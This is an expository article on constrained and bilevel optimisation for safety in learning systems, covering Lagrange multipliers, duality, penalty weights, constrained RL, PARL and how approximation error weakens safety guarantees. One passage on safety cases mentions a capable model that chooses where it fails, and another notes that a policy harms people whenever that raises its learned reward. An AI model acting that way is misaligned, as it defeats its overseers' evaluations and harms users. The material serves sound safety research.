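# Constrained and Bilevel Optimisation for Safety in Learning Systems, and How Approximation Error Weakens the Guarantees

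## Safety requirements as constraints: the basic ideas

Constrained optimisation means making one quantity as good as possible while keeping others within limits. An engineer might look for the lightest bridge that can carry a certain load, and a developer might want the most helpful language model that gives harmful answers at most one time in a hundred. Training a machine learning model is already optimisation, because an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve a score on data. Developers can therefore add a safety requirement to training as a constraint. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) lists fairness, robustness, calibration, privacy and safety among the requirements that researchers add this way, typically as limits on averages over data.

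An exact solution of such a problem meets its limits by definition. In practice nobody solves a large training problem exactly, so it matters how far the approximate solution can exceed those limits.

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, use this standard form (they also allow equality constraints):

minimise f₀(x) subject to f₁(x) ≤ 0, …, fₘ(x) ≤ 0.

Here x is whatever the optimiser may choose, which for a neural network is its parameters. The function f₀ is the *objective*, and each of the other functions is a *constraint*. Suppose C(x) is a safety cost, such as the fraction of harmful answers, and b is its limit. Then f₁(x) = C(x) − b is the *constraint violation*. A violation of 0.02 means the harmful fraction is two percentage points over the limit, and a value of zero or less means the model meets the requirement. The *feasible set* contains every x that satisfies all the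 constraints, and p* is the best objective value within it.

### An example to solve by hand

Take a single number y and the problem

minimise (y − 2)² subject to y ≤ 1.

Here y can represent how hard a system pushes on its task. Without the limit, the best choice is y = 2, which violates the constraint by 1. The objective falls as y moves from 1 towards 2, so the best feasible choice is at the limit, y = 1, which gives an optimal value of p* = 1.

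With a billion parameters there is no reading the answer off like this. The usual device is the *Lagrangian*, which adds the constraint to the objective with a weight λ ≥ 0:

L(y, λ) = (y − 2)² + λ(y − 1).

The weight λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier* or dual variable, sets the penalty for each unit of violation. For a fixed λ, minimising L is an unconstrained problem. The derivative 2(y − 2) + λ is zero at y = 2 − λ/2, so λ = 0 gives y = 2, λ = 1 gives y = 1.5, and λ = 3 gives y = 0.5, which is safer than necessary and worse at the task.

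The right λ follows from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are enough to prove a solution optimal when the problem is convex (bowl-shaped functions, no separate valleys). They require y ≤ 1, λ ≥ 0, a zero derivative of L in y, and λ(y − 1) = 0. The last condition, complementary slackness, means that a constraint has zero weight when the solution is not at its limit. If λ were 0, the derivative condition would give y = 2, which breaks the limit. So λ must be positive, which means y = 1, and then 2(1 − 2) + λ = 0 gives λ = 2.

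That 2 is a price. Move the limit from 1 to 1 + u and the best value becomes (1 − u)², whose slope at u = 0 is −2. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove the general rule λ* = −∂p*/∂u wherever strong duality holds (a term explained just below) and the derivative exists. Tightening the limit to 0.9 raises the best value from 1 to 1.21, close to the 0.2 increase that the multiplier predicts; loosening it to 1.1 lowers the value to 0.81. A developer who tightens a limit as insurance against sampling error pays roughly this price per unit. (A fixed penalty on the squared violation, which dispenses with the search for λ, leaves y somewhat above 1 at any finite weight.)

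Substituting y = 2 − λ/2 back into L gives the dual function g(λ) = λ − λ²/4. For every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is a lower bound on p*, because the term λ(y − 1) cannot be positive at a feasible y. The *dual problem* is to find the highest such bound, which here is g(2) = 1 = p*. The *duality gap* is the difference between p* and the best dual value, and *strong duality* means that this gap is zero. Strong duality usually holds for convex problems, but it needs a separate argument for neural networks.

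A training algorithm also has to search for λ. A simple rule is to minimise L at the current λ, add the violation to λ, and repeat. Starting from λ = 0, this produces y = 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, with the violation halving each time. After three updates, λ is 1.75 and the dual value is 0.984, within 2 per cent of the true answer, but y is still 12.5 per cent over the limit. In this example the shortfall in dual value is exactly the square of the violation, so it becomes small well before the violation does. The objective at y = 1.125 is 0.77, which is better than the best feasible value of 1, so someone who monitored only the objective would mistake the unsafe answer for an improvement.

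*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) draws the same distinction for learned models. A bound on the duality gap shows that the dual problem approximates the *value* of the constrained problem, but not that the resulting model is close to feasible. The problem is worse without convexity. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the dual solution then determines only an average of constraint values across several near-minimisers of the Lagrangian. For example, two models with harm rates of 0.5 and 1.5 per cent meet a 1 per cent limit on average, but the second model violates it.

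One more quantity recurs in nearly every bound. The *Slater margin* is the amount s = −f₁(x̃) by which some available solution x̃ satisfies the constraint with room to spare. For a convex problem, Slater's condition (some such solution exists, for every constraint at once) guarantees strong duality and an optimal multiplier. The size of the margin matters too. Since g(λ*) can be no larger than the Lagrangian at x̃,

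p* = g(λ*) ≤ f₀(x̃) − λ*s, and therefore λ* ≤ (f₀(x̃) − p*)/s.

In the example, y = 0 has margin 1 and objective 4, so λ* can be at most 3; its actual value is 2. When even the most cautious available model barely meets the limit, s is tiny and the upper bound on the multiplier is very large. Rahimi and colleagues stress that the margin depends on the data distribution as well as on the losses and the model class. The developer usually does not know that distribution, so a guarantee is hard to obtain in advance.

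### Decisions over time, and problems inside problems

Reinforcement learning trains a system that acts repeatedly, so a safety cost can build up over many steps. The standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Altman's work of 1999. At each step t the system observes a state and takes an action according to a policy π, its rule for choosing actions. It then receives a reward rₜ and incurs a cost cₜ. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, which makes later steps count for less, the problem is

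maximise E[Σ βᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ βᵗ cₜ] ≤ b.

The goal is to earn as much reward as possible on average while keeping the average total cost at or below b. Because the system maximises reward, the Lagrangian is now reward minus λ times the violation.

The limit in this definition applies to the expected cost, so a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in the hundredth satisfies a limit of 1. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) warns that the limit and the cost must be on the same scale, because the limit in many benchmark tasks is an undiscounted total per episode. If an episode of 1,000 steps has a total cost of 25, spread evenly, and β = 0.99, the discounted cost is about 2.5. A developer who used 25 as the discounted limit would therefore permit ten times the intended harm.

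A *bilevel problem* is one in which a variable must itself solve another optimisation problem:

minimise F(x, y) over x and y, subject to y minimising G(x, ·).

For example, x might be the mix of training data a developer selects, G the training loss, y the model training produces, and F the harm evaluators measure in that model. The developer sets x directly but can influence y only through training. The *lower-level gap*, G(x, y) minus the smallest value of G(x, ·), measures how far training fell short of minimising the loss. It is zero only if training solves the lower-level problem exactly.

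### Four sources of error

Learning theory long split the error of a trained model in two: the part due to a limited family of models and the part due to limited data. In 2007 Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added a third part for an optimiser that stops early. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, put the three into one inequality. On average, the excess of a trained network's expected loss over the best achievable loss is at most

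representation error + 2 × estimation error + optimisation error.

*Representation error* is the excess loss of the best network in the chosen class. *Estimation error* is the largest difference, over that class, between expected loss and loss on the sample. *Optimisation error* is the trained network's sample loss minus the lowest sample loss in the class. Jiao and colleagues call the first two approximation error and statistical error. Much of the theory they review assumes that the optimisation error is zero. The analyses they present that bound all three errors rely on a special architecture of parallel subnetworks and a particular form of gradient descent.

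The errors above all concern the loss. A safety limit adds a fourth, *specification error*: the difference between the safety cost used in training and the harm it is meant to measure. The corresponding problem for rewards is finding an objective that matches the developer's intentions. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treat this as one of the two main components of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A milder specification error appears whenever a developer replaces a safety metric that is hard to optimise with a smooth one that is easier. Rahimi and colleagues note that for constraints such as false-positive rates, a model that satisfies the smooth version is not in general guaranteed to satisfy the original.

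Suppose a developer trains a chat model under a limit of b = 1 per cent harmful answers, as scored by an automatic classifier. Write H for the true harm rate, C for the rate that the classifier would report over all users' prompts, and Ĉ for its rate on the training prompts. Let x̂ be the trained model and x° the model that a perfect optimiser would have returned from the same class by the same method. Then

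H(x̂) − b = [H(x̂) − C(x̂)] + [C(x̂) − Ĉ(x̂)] + [Ĉ(x̂) − Ĉ(x°)] + [Ĉ(x°) − b].

The terms cancel in pairs, so this is an identity and needs no assumptions. With invented numbers, reading from the right:

- Perfect optimisation in this class would give 1.1 per cent. The network is too small to separate dangerous chemistry questions from homework, and the multiplier method settles on a model slightly over the limit: 0.1 points of representation error. (Representation error can also show up as lost usefulness, if the model meets the limit by refusing the homework.)
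- The run ended while the multiplier was still rising, and the harm rate on the training prompts is 1.3 per cent: 0.2 points of optimisation error.
- Over all users' prompts the classifier would flag 1.5 per cent, because the training prompts were a slightly lucky sample: 0.2 points of estimation error.
- Human reviewers would count 2.1 per cent, since the classifier misses harmful answers in languages it rarely saw: 0.6 points of specification error.

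The true violation is 1.1 points, of which the training log shows 0.3. More steps, more data and a larger network can each shrink one of the first three errors, but none of them reduces the classifier's error.

A stopping tolerance that is harmless for average loss may be too loose for a safety constraint. For a linear model with d parameters and n examples, Bottou and Bousquet bound the combined estimation and optimisation error by a constant times ρ + √(d/n), where ρ is the tolerance at which the optimiser stops. Reducing ρ far below √(d/n) therefore gains almost nothing, and when computing time is the bottleneck, a less precise optimiser that processes more examples can do better. This advice is sound for average loss but does not carry over directly to constraints. In the hand-solved example, the value error was under 2 per cent, but the safety limit was violated by 12.5 per cent.

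### Guarantees after finite computation

A *non-asymptotic guarantee* bounds the error or the violation after a stated, finite amount of work. A typical one has the form: with probability at least 1 − δ, after T training steps on n samples,

C(x̂) − b ≤ ε(T, n, δ),

where ε is an explicit formula. For the multiplier rule in the example, the violation after T updates is exactly 2⁻ᵀ, so ten updates bring it below 0.001. An asymptotic guarantee would establish only that the violation tends to zero. That is equally true of 1/ln T, which after a million steps is still about 0.07. Some finite bounds also contain a floor: Rahimi and colleagues describe earlier results for constrained learning in which a residual violation remains however much data the developer collects.

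Alignment researchers want bounds like these for safety cases. *Safety cases at AISI*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines a safety case as an organised argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting, whether a training run or a deployment. One strategy is to design a training objective whose optimum is provably safe, but the proof then applies to a real model only if training got close to that optimum. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) treats convergence as a separate step in the argument and observes that the available proofs of efficient convergence cover convex losses, which today's models do not have. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a system that learns by debating a copy of itself before a judge. Their first key claim is that training reached an *approximate* equilibrium, since an exact one is out of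 reach. Their evidence for convergence is that further training brings diminishing returns and that outputs look roughly reasonable, which falls far short of a bound. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects more broadly that alignment safety cases depart from the established methods of safety-critical engineering. Even a proven error rate of ε does not specify which cases fail. Standard learning theory treats the failures as random draws from the data, but UK AISI's worst case is a capable model that can choose where it fails.

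## Where a safety requirement can be placed in a learning problem

A company that wants its assistant to do little harm must choose which quantity to limit and which optimisation problem to put the limit in. In the bilevel notation above, y is the trained model and x is whatever the designer sets before training, such as the data mix or the reward. Let q be a user's query, c(y, q) the harm of the model's answer on a scale from 0 to 1, C(y) the average harm over all queries, and U(y) the model's usefulness.

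### Limits on the learner

The most direct placement is to maximise U(y) subject to a limit on harm. The limit can apply to

- the expected cost: E[c(y, q)] ≤ b;
- the probability of serious harm: P[c(y, q) > a] ≤ α;
- every input: c(y, q) ≤ a for all q.

A model meets a limit of b = 0.01 on mean harm if every answer has harm 0.01, or if 1 per cent of answers have the maximum harm of 1 and the rest have none (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01). At a million queries a day, the second case gives 10,000 answers with harm 1, and they could all go to speakers of one language. The limit does restrict how often serious harm can occur. Because harm is never negative, at most a share b/a of queries can have harm a or more (Markov's inequality), so here at most 2 per cent can reach 0.5.

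A probability limit restricts how often harm exceeds the threshold a and ignores its size on either side. With a = 0.1 and α = 0.5 per cent, a model may have harm 0.1 on 99.5 per cent of queries and harm 1 on the others. Its average is then about 0.105, ten times the mean-cost limit. Neither limit implies the other, and they can select different models. Suppose training could produce any of these four (the numbers are invented):

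| Model | Harm of its answers | Average harm | Share above 0.1 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 on 0.8% of queries, otherwise 0 | 0.008 | 0.8% | 90 |
| 2 | 1 on 0.1%, 0.08 on 40%, otherwise 0 | 0.033 | 0.1% | 87 |
| 3 | 0.06 on half, otherwise 0 | 0.030 | 0% | 84 |
| 4 | 0 everywhere; refuses nearly everything | 0 | 0% | 20 |

The mean-cost limit of 0.01 selects model 1, the probability limit selects model 2, and a limit of 0.1 on every query selects model 3.

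*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies limits that apply to every input, and points out that averages hide even more failures when there are several requirements. Suppose a developer limits average harm and average leakage of private data to 0.5 each. Half the users get harmless answers that leak everything, and the other half get harmful answers that leak nothing. Both limits hold, but no user gets an answer that is acceptable for both harm and privacy.

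Training uses only a sample of queries, so it cannot verify that a limit holds for every query. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) defined a realistic target for the learner, which is to return, given enough samples and with probability 1 − δ, a model that is approximately optimal and approximately feasible. For per-input limits, Boero and colleagues take "approximately feasible" to mean that the limit holds on at least 1 − ε of inputs. With finite data, a per-input limit thus becomes a probability limit, and violations in the remaining share ε can be any size.

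An example in the paper shows how large that violation can be. The learner picks a number y to minimise (y − 1)² subject to y ≤ q for every q between 0 and 1. The true answer is y = 0, but the learner returns the smallest q in its sample. By the paper's formula, 1,000 samples are enough for 95 per cent confidence that this y breaks the limit on at most 0.3 per cent of inputs, whatever their distribution. If q is uniform, the worst violation is also about 0.003. If small values are so rare that the share of inputs below q shrinks like e^(−1/q), the worst violation can be about 0.17, and it can still be 0.08 with a million samples.

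In the Lagrangian of such a problem, every input has its own multiplier. Boero and colleagues show that the optimal multiplier at an input equals the sensitivity of the optimum to that input's limit, divided by the input's probability. Rare inputs whose limits strongly affect the optimum therefore get very large multipliers. Boero and colleagues cap the multipliers, which amounts to permitting violations, preferably on few inputs, with a fixed penalty per unit of violation. On a task that involved classifying agentic workflows for coding, training with per-input limits reduced the largest losses and made performance more even across data sources.

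### Limits over a whole episode

For a system that acts over many steps, developers can limit harm per step or per episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven such limits. For a robot with a set of unsafe states and episodes of 100 steps, the expected number of unsafe steps is never smaller than the probability of at least one (Boole's inequality), so limiting the expected number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 0.01. Limiting the probability does not limit the expected number to the same value. A robot that falls into a pit in 1 per cent of episodes and lies there for 80 steps has an unsafe episode with probability 0.01, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.8. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable expected-cost limit can imply a high probability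 of staying in the safe set throughout, although the two are not equivalent. A developer who limits the expected number in place of the probability still meets the probability limit, but rules out some policies that would also have met it.

Averaging safety over time steps can overstate the chance that a whole episode is safe. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a chance constraint with one on the average probability of being in the safe set at each time step, because ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can optimise that average. A robot that is safe for the first 99 steps of every episode and unsafe on the 100th has an average of 0.99 but never completes a safe episode. The paper therefore treats the averaged condition as necessary but not sufficient, and tightens it to preserve safety up to a chosen horizon. By Boole's inequality, an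 average of 0.9999 is enough for a 99 per cent chance that all 100 steps are safe.

The strictest limits hold in every episode. Wachi and colleagues prove that limiting the total cost of each episode is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to whatever remains of the episode's limit. Without discounting, for example, if the limit is 1 and a policy has already incurred a cost of 0.9, its next action must add at most 0.1. They observe that such limits usually increase safety and reduce reward.

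### Usefulness only among the safest models

A limit b can be impossible to meet. If no model in the class has average harm below 0.02, the problem with b = 0.01 has no solution. Making safety the lower-level objective avoids this. The developer first finds the lowest achievable harm and then looks for the most useful model that attains it:

maximise U(y) subject to y minimising C.

Optimisation researchers call this a *simple bilevel problem* because the lower-level problem does not depend on any choice by a designer. Solving it exactly guarantees that no model in the class has lower average harm than the one selected. But any reduction in harm, however small, takes priority over any gain in usefulness, so in the table above it selects model 4, which refuses nearly everything. This placement is more attractive when many models tie for the lowest harm, since usefulness then decides among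 them.

In *Theoretical smoothing frameworks for nonsmooth simple bilevel problems*, Alcantara and Takeda (2025) rewrite the lower level of any bilevel problem as an ordinary constraint, g(x, y) − v(x) ≤ 0, where v(x) is the best lower-level value. Without a designer's variable x, v is a single number, C_min, and the constraint is C(y) − C_min ≤ 0. The left side is never negative, so the Slater margin is zero and the earlier bound on the multiplier gives no finite value. Alcantara and Takeda note that feasible points of the exact problem violate a standard regularity condition, while those of the relaxed problem, C(y) ≤ C_min + ε, satisfy it automatically.

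The drawback of this relaxation is that, as ε shrinks and the developer comes closer to requiring the safest model, each further unit of safety sacrifices more usefulness. In a variant of the earlier hand-solved example, let the harm be y² and the task loss (y − 2)². The safest choice is y = 0, with task loss 4. With ε = 0.01, y can rise to 0.1, the loss falls to 3.61 and the multiplier is 19. With ε = 0.0001, the multiplier is 199.

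### Safety as the designer's objective

A developer who can filter the fine-tuning data but cannot change the training objective can still place safety at the upper level, as in the bilevel example of the previous section:

minimise C(y) over x, subject to y minimising the training loss G(x, ·).

SEAL, which selects fine-tuning data for language models, takes this form. An exact solution guarantees that no other available x leads to a safer trained model, but it does not guarantee any particular level of safety. If every available data mix leads to 3 per cent harmful answers, the best mix does too. A developer who needs a particular level of safety has to add C(y) ≤ b as an upper-level constraint.

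Several models can also reach the same lowest training loss. Suppose two do, one with 0.2 per cent harmful answers and the other with 4 per cent. The formula minimises over y as well as x, so it assigns the data mix 0.2 per cent, but a real run could return either model. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) instead defines the upper-level objective as the expected result of one fixed, randomised training algorithm. If that algorithm returns each model half the time, the objective is 2.1 per cent. This value is well defined even when training has many optima, but it depends on the algorithm, so a different optimiser or stopping time can change it.

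### PARL: alignment as a bilevel problem

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer repeatedly trains a policy on the current reward model, asks people which they prefer in pairs of the policy's behaviours, and refits the reward model to those preferences. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that the refit optimises the wrong objective. It treats the comparisons as fixed data, although the reward model shaped the policy that generated the behaviours. Changing the reward parameters therefore also changes the behaviours that people will judge next.

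If a cleaning robot's reward model overvalues speed, it can still predict people's choices well while the policy is slow, because every comparison involves slow behaviour. Retraining then produces a fast robot that knocks over vases. No earlier comparison covered this behaviour, so the reward model's good fit to those comparisons could not reveal the problem.

PARL makes the dependence explicit. With x as the reward parameters and y as the policy, its version of RLHF is:

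maximise over x the expected log-likelihood of people's choices between τ₀ and τ₁, where policy y generates both behaviours,

subject to y maximising expected discounted reward under x.

The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts that people prefer τ₀ with probability e^R₀ / (e^R₀ + e^R₁), where R₀ and R₁ are the total rewards of the two behaviours. This probability is 73 per cent when R₀ is 1 higher than R₁, and 95 per cent when it is 3 higher.

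The gradient of this objective has two parts. The first measures how changing the reward parameters affects the predictions for the current pairs, and an ordinary refit computes only this part. The second measures how changing the reward parameters affects the trained policy, and therefore which pairs will arise. Computing the second part requires the derivative of the trained policy with respect to the reward, which involves inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the lower-level objective. The algorithm, A-PARL, approximates full training with K policy-gradient steps before each reward update.

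Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, after T reward updates, the average squared gradient of the upper-level objective is at most a constant divided by T. They assume a unique lower-level optimum and a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can vanish only at a global optimum. They also assume exact gradients and second derivatives, whereas a real run would use sampled estimates. A small gradient means the reward parameters are close to a stationary point, but it does not bound harm. In simulated robot tasks such as walking and opening a door, A-PARL needed up to 63 per cent fewer samples than earlier methods. These tests replaced human raters with programs that compared behaviours using the true reward, sometimes with errors added deliberately.

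The likelihood objective also measures how predictable people's choices are, not how good the behaviour is. If one reward model leads to a policy for which people judge pairs of behaviours the same way 99 per cent of the time, a perfect predictor scores about −0.06 per pair. If another leads to a policy whose behaviours are all so good that people split evenly, no predictor can score better than −0.69. Without a further term, the objective favours the first reward model. PARL's general form allows such a term, because the upper level can include any score the designer gives to the policy's behaviour, plus a regulariser on the reward parameters. The lower level has no safety constraint, so the policy will cause harm whenever doing so increases its total learned reward.

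### A learner with its own safety budget

Saxena and Aggarwal put a constrained Markov decision process at the lower level. The designer's variable now has two parts, the reward r and the cost model k, and the learner responds within a budget (they write safety as a return that must be non-negative; the form here is equivalent):

minimise G(r, k, y) over r and k, subject to y maximising expected reward under r among policies with expected cost under k of at most b.

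If training solves the lower level exactly, the policy stays within the budget whatever reward the designer chooses. With finite training, the policy meets the budget only approximately, and in the analysis only on average over training runs.

In *reward design*, k is fixed and the designer adds a bonus to a known task reward. The objective G is the negative of the trained policy's task reward, plus a penalty on the size of the bonus parameters. With exact training the bonus would be useless, because training on the task reward alone would already find the best policy within the cost limit. The bonus helps because training is finite. A robot rewarded for approaching a door may learn to open it within the available steps, while the cost limit still applies to everything it does on the way.

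In *constraint inference*, the reward is known and the designer looks for the cost model that explains an expert's behaviour. G is the average negative log-probability that the trained policy assigns to the expert's actions. Suppose a delivery robot can go through the loading bay in 3 minutes, along the corridor in 5 or down the stairs in 9, and the expert always takes the corridor. A cost model that forbids the loading bay makes the corridor the best route and explains the data perfectly. So does one that forbids both the bay and the stairs. The demonstrations don't show whether the stairs are safe, because the expert had no reason to use them, but a robot with the first cost model will take them if the corridor is closed. The expert may also have avoided the bay because it is noisy, in which case both models treat a preference as a safety requirement.

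Examples of unsafe behaviour can resolve some of this ambiguity. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) starts from a small set of safe and unsafe trajectories and a logical template with blanks, such as "always stay at least p metres from the obstacle", where p is unknown. One level of the problem searches for p while the other trains a policy under the resulting constraint, and a human expert labels the new policy's behaviour as safe or unsafe for the next round. In the paper's case studies, the policies performed about as well as policies trained with the true constraints. Someone must supply the right template, and the policy may behave unsafely while it generates examples for labelling.

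### The same assistant under each placement

For the company with the assistant, the placements differ in who controls what, and in which mistakes reach users:

| Placement | The designer sets | Training determines | Assumed known | Left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the learner | the limit | the assistant | a harm score for every answer | with an average limit, users who receive the concentrated harm; with a per-query limit, queries missing from the data |
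| Usefulness among the safest | at most a tolerance ε | the assistant | a harm score and the lowest achievable harm | users with legitimate requests, if refusing is safest |
| Safety as the designer's objective | the data mix | the assistant | how training responds to each mix | all users, if every mix leads to a harmful model |
| PARL | the reward model | the policy | people's comparisons of its answers | anyone harmed in ways the raters do not notice |
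| Reward design within a budget | the reward | the policy | the cost model and the budget | anyone harmed in ways the cost model omits |
| Constraint inference | the cost model | the policy | the reward and expert demonstrations | anyone exposed to dangers that the expert had no reason to avoid |

All six rows concern the assistant after training. Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after they have converged. This difference matters most when the assistant learns from live users.

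Where a company can place a safety requirement also depends on which variables it controls. A company that runs a fine-tuning service but lets customers choose the data does not control x, though it can still impose a limit on the learner. A company that publishes its model's weights controls only the released model, not the later data or training. It can therefore include safety only as an upper-level objective over the models that other people will train from the release. The company would have to guess their data and algorithms, and its guarantee would not cover anyone who trains differently.

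## Penalties: how much violation a finite weight leaves

Standard training software minimises a single number, so the simplest way to impose a limit on a learner is to add a penalty to the loss when the learner exceeds the limit. The excess is v(y) = max(0, f₁(y)), which is zero at every feasible point. Developers usually add either γv² or γv, where γ is a fixed weight. The squared penalty always leaves some violation, while the linear one can leave none.

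### Squared and linear penalties

Take the earlier problem of minimising (y − 2)² subject to y ≤ 1, where the best feasible value is 1 and the multiplier λ* is 2. With the squared penalty, the training objective is

(y − 2)² + γ·max(0, y − 1)².

Above the limit the derivative is 2(y − 2) + 2γ(y − 1), which is zero at y = 1 + 1/(1 + γ). The violation is therefore 1/(1 + γ), or 0.01 at γ = 99, and no finite weight brings it to zero. With the linear penalty, the objective is

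(y − 2)² + γ·max(0, y − 1).

Above the limit y = 1, the derivative of the penalised objective is zero at y = 2 − γ/2, so the minimum violates the limit by 1 − γ/2 when γ is below 2. When γ is 2 or more, the minimum is at y = 1 and there is no violation.

The multiplier explains the difference because it is the rate at which violation improves the objective near the limit, here λ* = 2. A linear penalty adds γ for every unit of violation, starting with the first, so violation no longer improves the penalised objective once γ reaches 2. The squared penalty has slope 2γv, which is close to zero when the violation v is tiny. For any finite γ, increasing the violation therefore improves the penalised objective until v reaches about λ*/(2γ).

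A linear penalty also differs from a Lagrangian with a fixed multiplier, in which being safer than necessary lowers the total. At weight 3, the minimum is at y = 0.5 for the Lagrangian and at y = 1 for the linear penalty.

### When a finite weight is enough

A penalty is *exact* if some finite weight makes the constrained solution a minimum of the penalised objective. Burke (1991), in *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization*, credits the idea to papers by Eremin (1966) and Zangwill (1967). Han and Mangasarian (1979), in *Exact Penalty Functions in Nonlinear Programming*, generalised Zangwill's result for convex problems. They assume that the objective and inequality constraints are convex, any equality constraints are linear, and Slater's condition holds. Every constrained solution then minimises the penalised objective, provided the weight is at least a certain norm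 of the multipliers. This norm is the largest multiplier if the penalty adds up the excesses over all limits, and the sum of the multipliers if it counts only the largest excess. For two limits with multipliers 2 and 5, the weight must be at least 5 with the first penalty and 7 with the second.

At the threshold weight, infeasible points can have the same penalised value as the solution. If the problem is to minimise −2y subject to y ≤ 1, then at γ = 2 every y above 1 has the same penalised value as y = 1. For any larger γ, y = 1 is the only minimiser.

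Without convexity, whether an exact weight exists depends on how much a small relaxation of the limits can improve the objective. Burke shows that a finite weight makes a solution a local minimum of the penalised objective exactly when the problem is *calm* there, meaning that relaxing the limits by u improves the objective nearby by at most a constant times u. *Norm-Cone Conjugation for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives a global counterpart, in which a weight is exact exactly when it bounds the improvement per unit of relaxation for relaxations of every size.

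In the earlier variant, harm is y², task loss is (y − 2)², and the developer demands the lowest possible harm. This problem is not calm, because the reduction in task loss per unit of permitted harm grows without bound as the permitted harm shrinks. As a result, no finite penalty weight is exact. Penalties on lower-level optimality are also affected by this problem.

### From optimisation error to violation

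These results concern exact minimisers. Suppose that, in a problem with strong duality and an optimal multiplier λ*, training instead returns a point ŷ whose linearly penalised value is within ε of the minimum. We can bound the constraint violation at ŷ in three steps.

1. The Lagrangian at λ* is never below p*, so f₀(ŷ) + λ*f₁(ŷ) ≥ p*. Since f₁ is at most v, it follows that f₀(ŷ) ≥ p* − λ*v(ŷ). Exceeding the limit by v therefore improves the objective by at most λ*v.
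2. The constrained solution has no excess, so its penalised value is p*, and the smallest penalised value is at most p*. Hence f₀(ŷ) + γv(ŷ) ≤ p* + ε.
3. Combining the two inequalities gives (γ − λ*)v(ŷ) ≤ ε. If γ > λ*, then

v(ŷ) ≤ ε/(γ − λ*).

With γ = 4 and ε = 0.02, the bound in the example is 0.02/(4 − 2) = 0.01. A point that exceeds the limit by v has penalised value 1 + 2v + v². This is within 0.02 of the minimum when v is at most 0.00995, so the bound is nearly tight.

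The same steps with a squared penalty give γv² − λ*v ≤ ε, so v ≤ (λ* + √(λ*² + 4γε))/(2γ). At γ = 99 and ε = 0.02 this bound is 0.028, and the true worst case is 0.024. Stopping the run early can therefore more than double the violation, which is 0.01 at the exact minimiser.

Lu, Monteiro and Yuan (2009), in *Convex Optimization Methods for Dimension Reduction and Coefficient Estimation*, prove the linear bound with λ* replaced by the upper bound on the multiplier from the Slater margin. That upper bound is 3 in the example, so the bound on the violation at γ = 4 is 0.02 instead of 0.01. They also show how to remove the violation v afterwards by averaging ŷ with the cautious point x̃ in the proportion 1 to v/s, where s is the margin. The result is feasible, and its objective is still within ε of p*. In the example, averaging y = 1.00995 with y = 0 gives exactly 1. The proof needs convexity,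 so it gives no guarantee for averaging the parameters of two neural networks.

Increasing γ reduces the violation given by the formula only if ε grows more slowly than γ − 2, and ε is an error in the penalised objective, which grows with γ. If an algorithm can place y only to within 0.01 of the right answer, the error at y = 1.01 is about 0.01(γ − 2). Dividing this error by γ − 2 gives 0.01 again, however large γ is.

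### What goes wrong in practice

The developer does not know λ*. For convex problems, Lu, Monteiro and Yuan suggest a safe weight computed from a cautious point and any lower bound on the optimal value. In the example, the objective is a square, so 0 is a lower bound, and the cautious point y = 0 gives a weight of (4 − 0)/1 = 4. If the margin were 0.01 instead of 1, the weight would be 400.

Large weights slow training down. Suppose the model has a second parameter z with loss z², unrelated to the limit. With a squared penalty at γ = 99, the curvature above the limit is 200 in y and 2 in z. Gradient descent becomes unstable in y if its step size exceeds 0.01. At a step size of 0.005, the error in z shrinks by 1 per cent per step, so halving it takes 69 steps. Reducing the violation to 0.001 requires γ = 999. The step size must then be about ten times smaller, and halving the error in z takes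 about 690 steps. A problem whose curvature differs this much between directions is called *ill-conditioned*.

A linear penalty has a kink at the limit, and a large weight makes the kink severe. At γ = 100 and a step size of 0.01, one step from just above y = 1 lands near y = 0.02, much further below the limit than necessary. Burke traces a long controversy over exact penalties to this lack of smoothness. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) analyses a compromise that is quadratic for excesses up to a chosen tolerance and linear beyond it. The minimiser then exceeds the limit by at most the tolerance, provided the weight is above a finite threshold. With tolerance 0.01 and γ = 4, the violation in the example is about 0.005, but the curvature just above the limit is 402, so the problem is again poorly conditioned.

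In non-convex problems, a linear penalty can also need a weight well above the multiplier before its global minimum satisfies the constraint. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives the example of choosing an angle x between 0° and 90° to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε. The cosine falls as the angle grows, so for ε = 0.5 the solution is 30°, where the multiplier is 0.58. A linear penalty on the excess has its global minimum at 30° only from γ = 1.73 on, three times the multiplier, because moving to 90° lowers the cosine more per unit of violation than a small step past 30° does.

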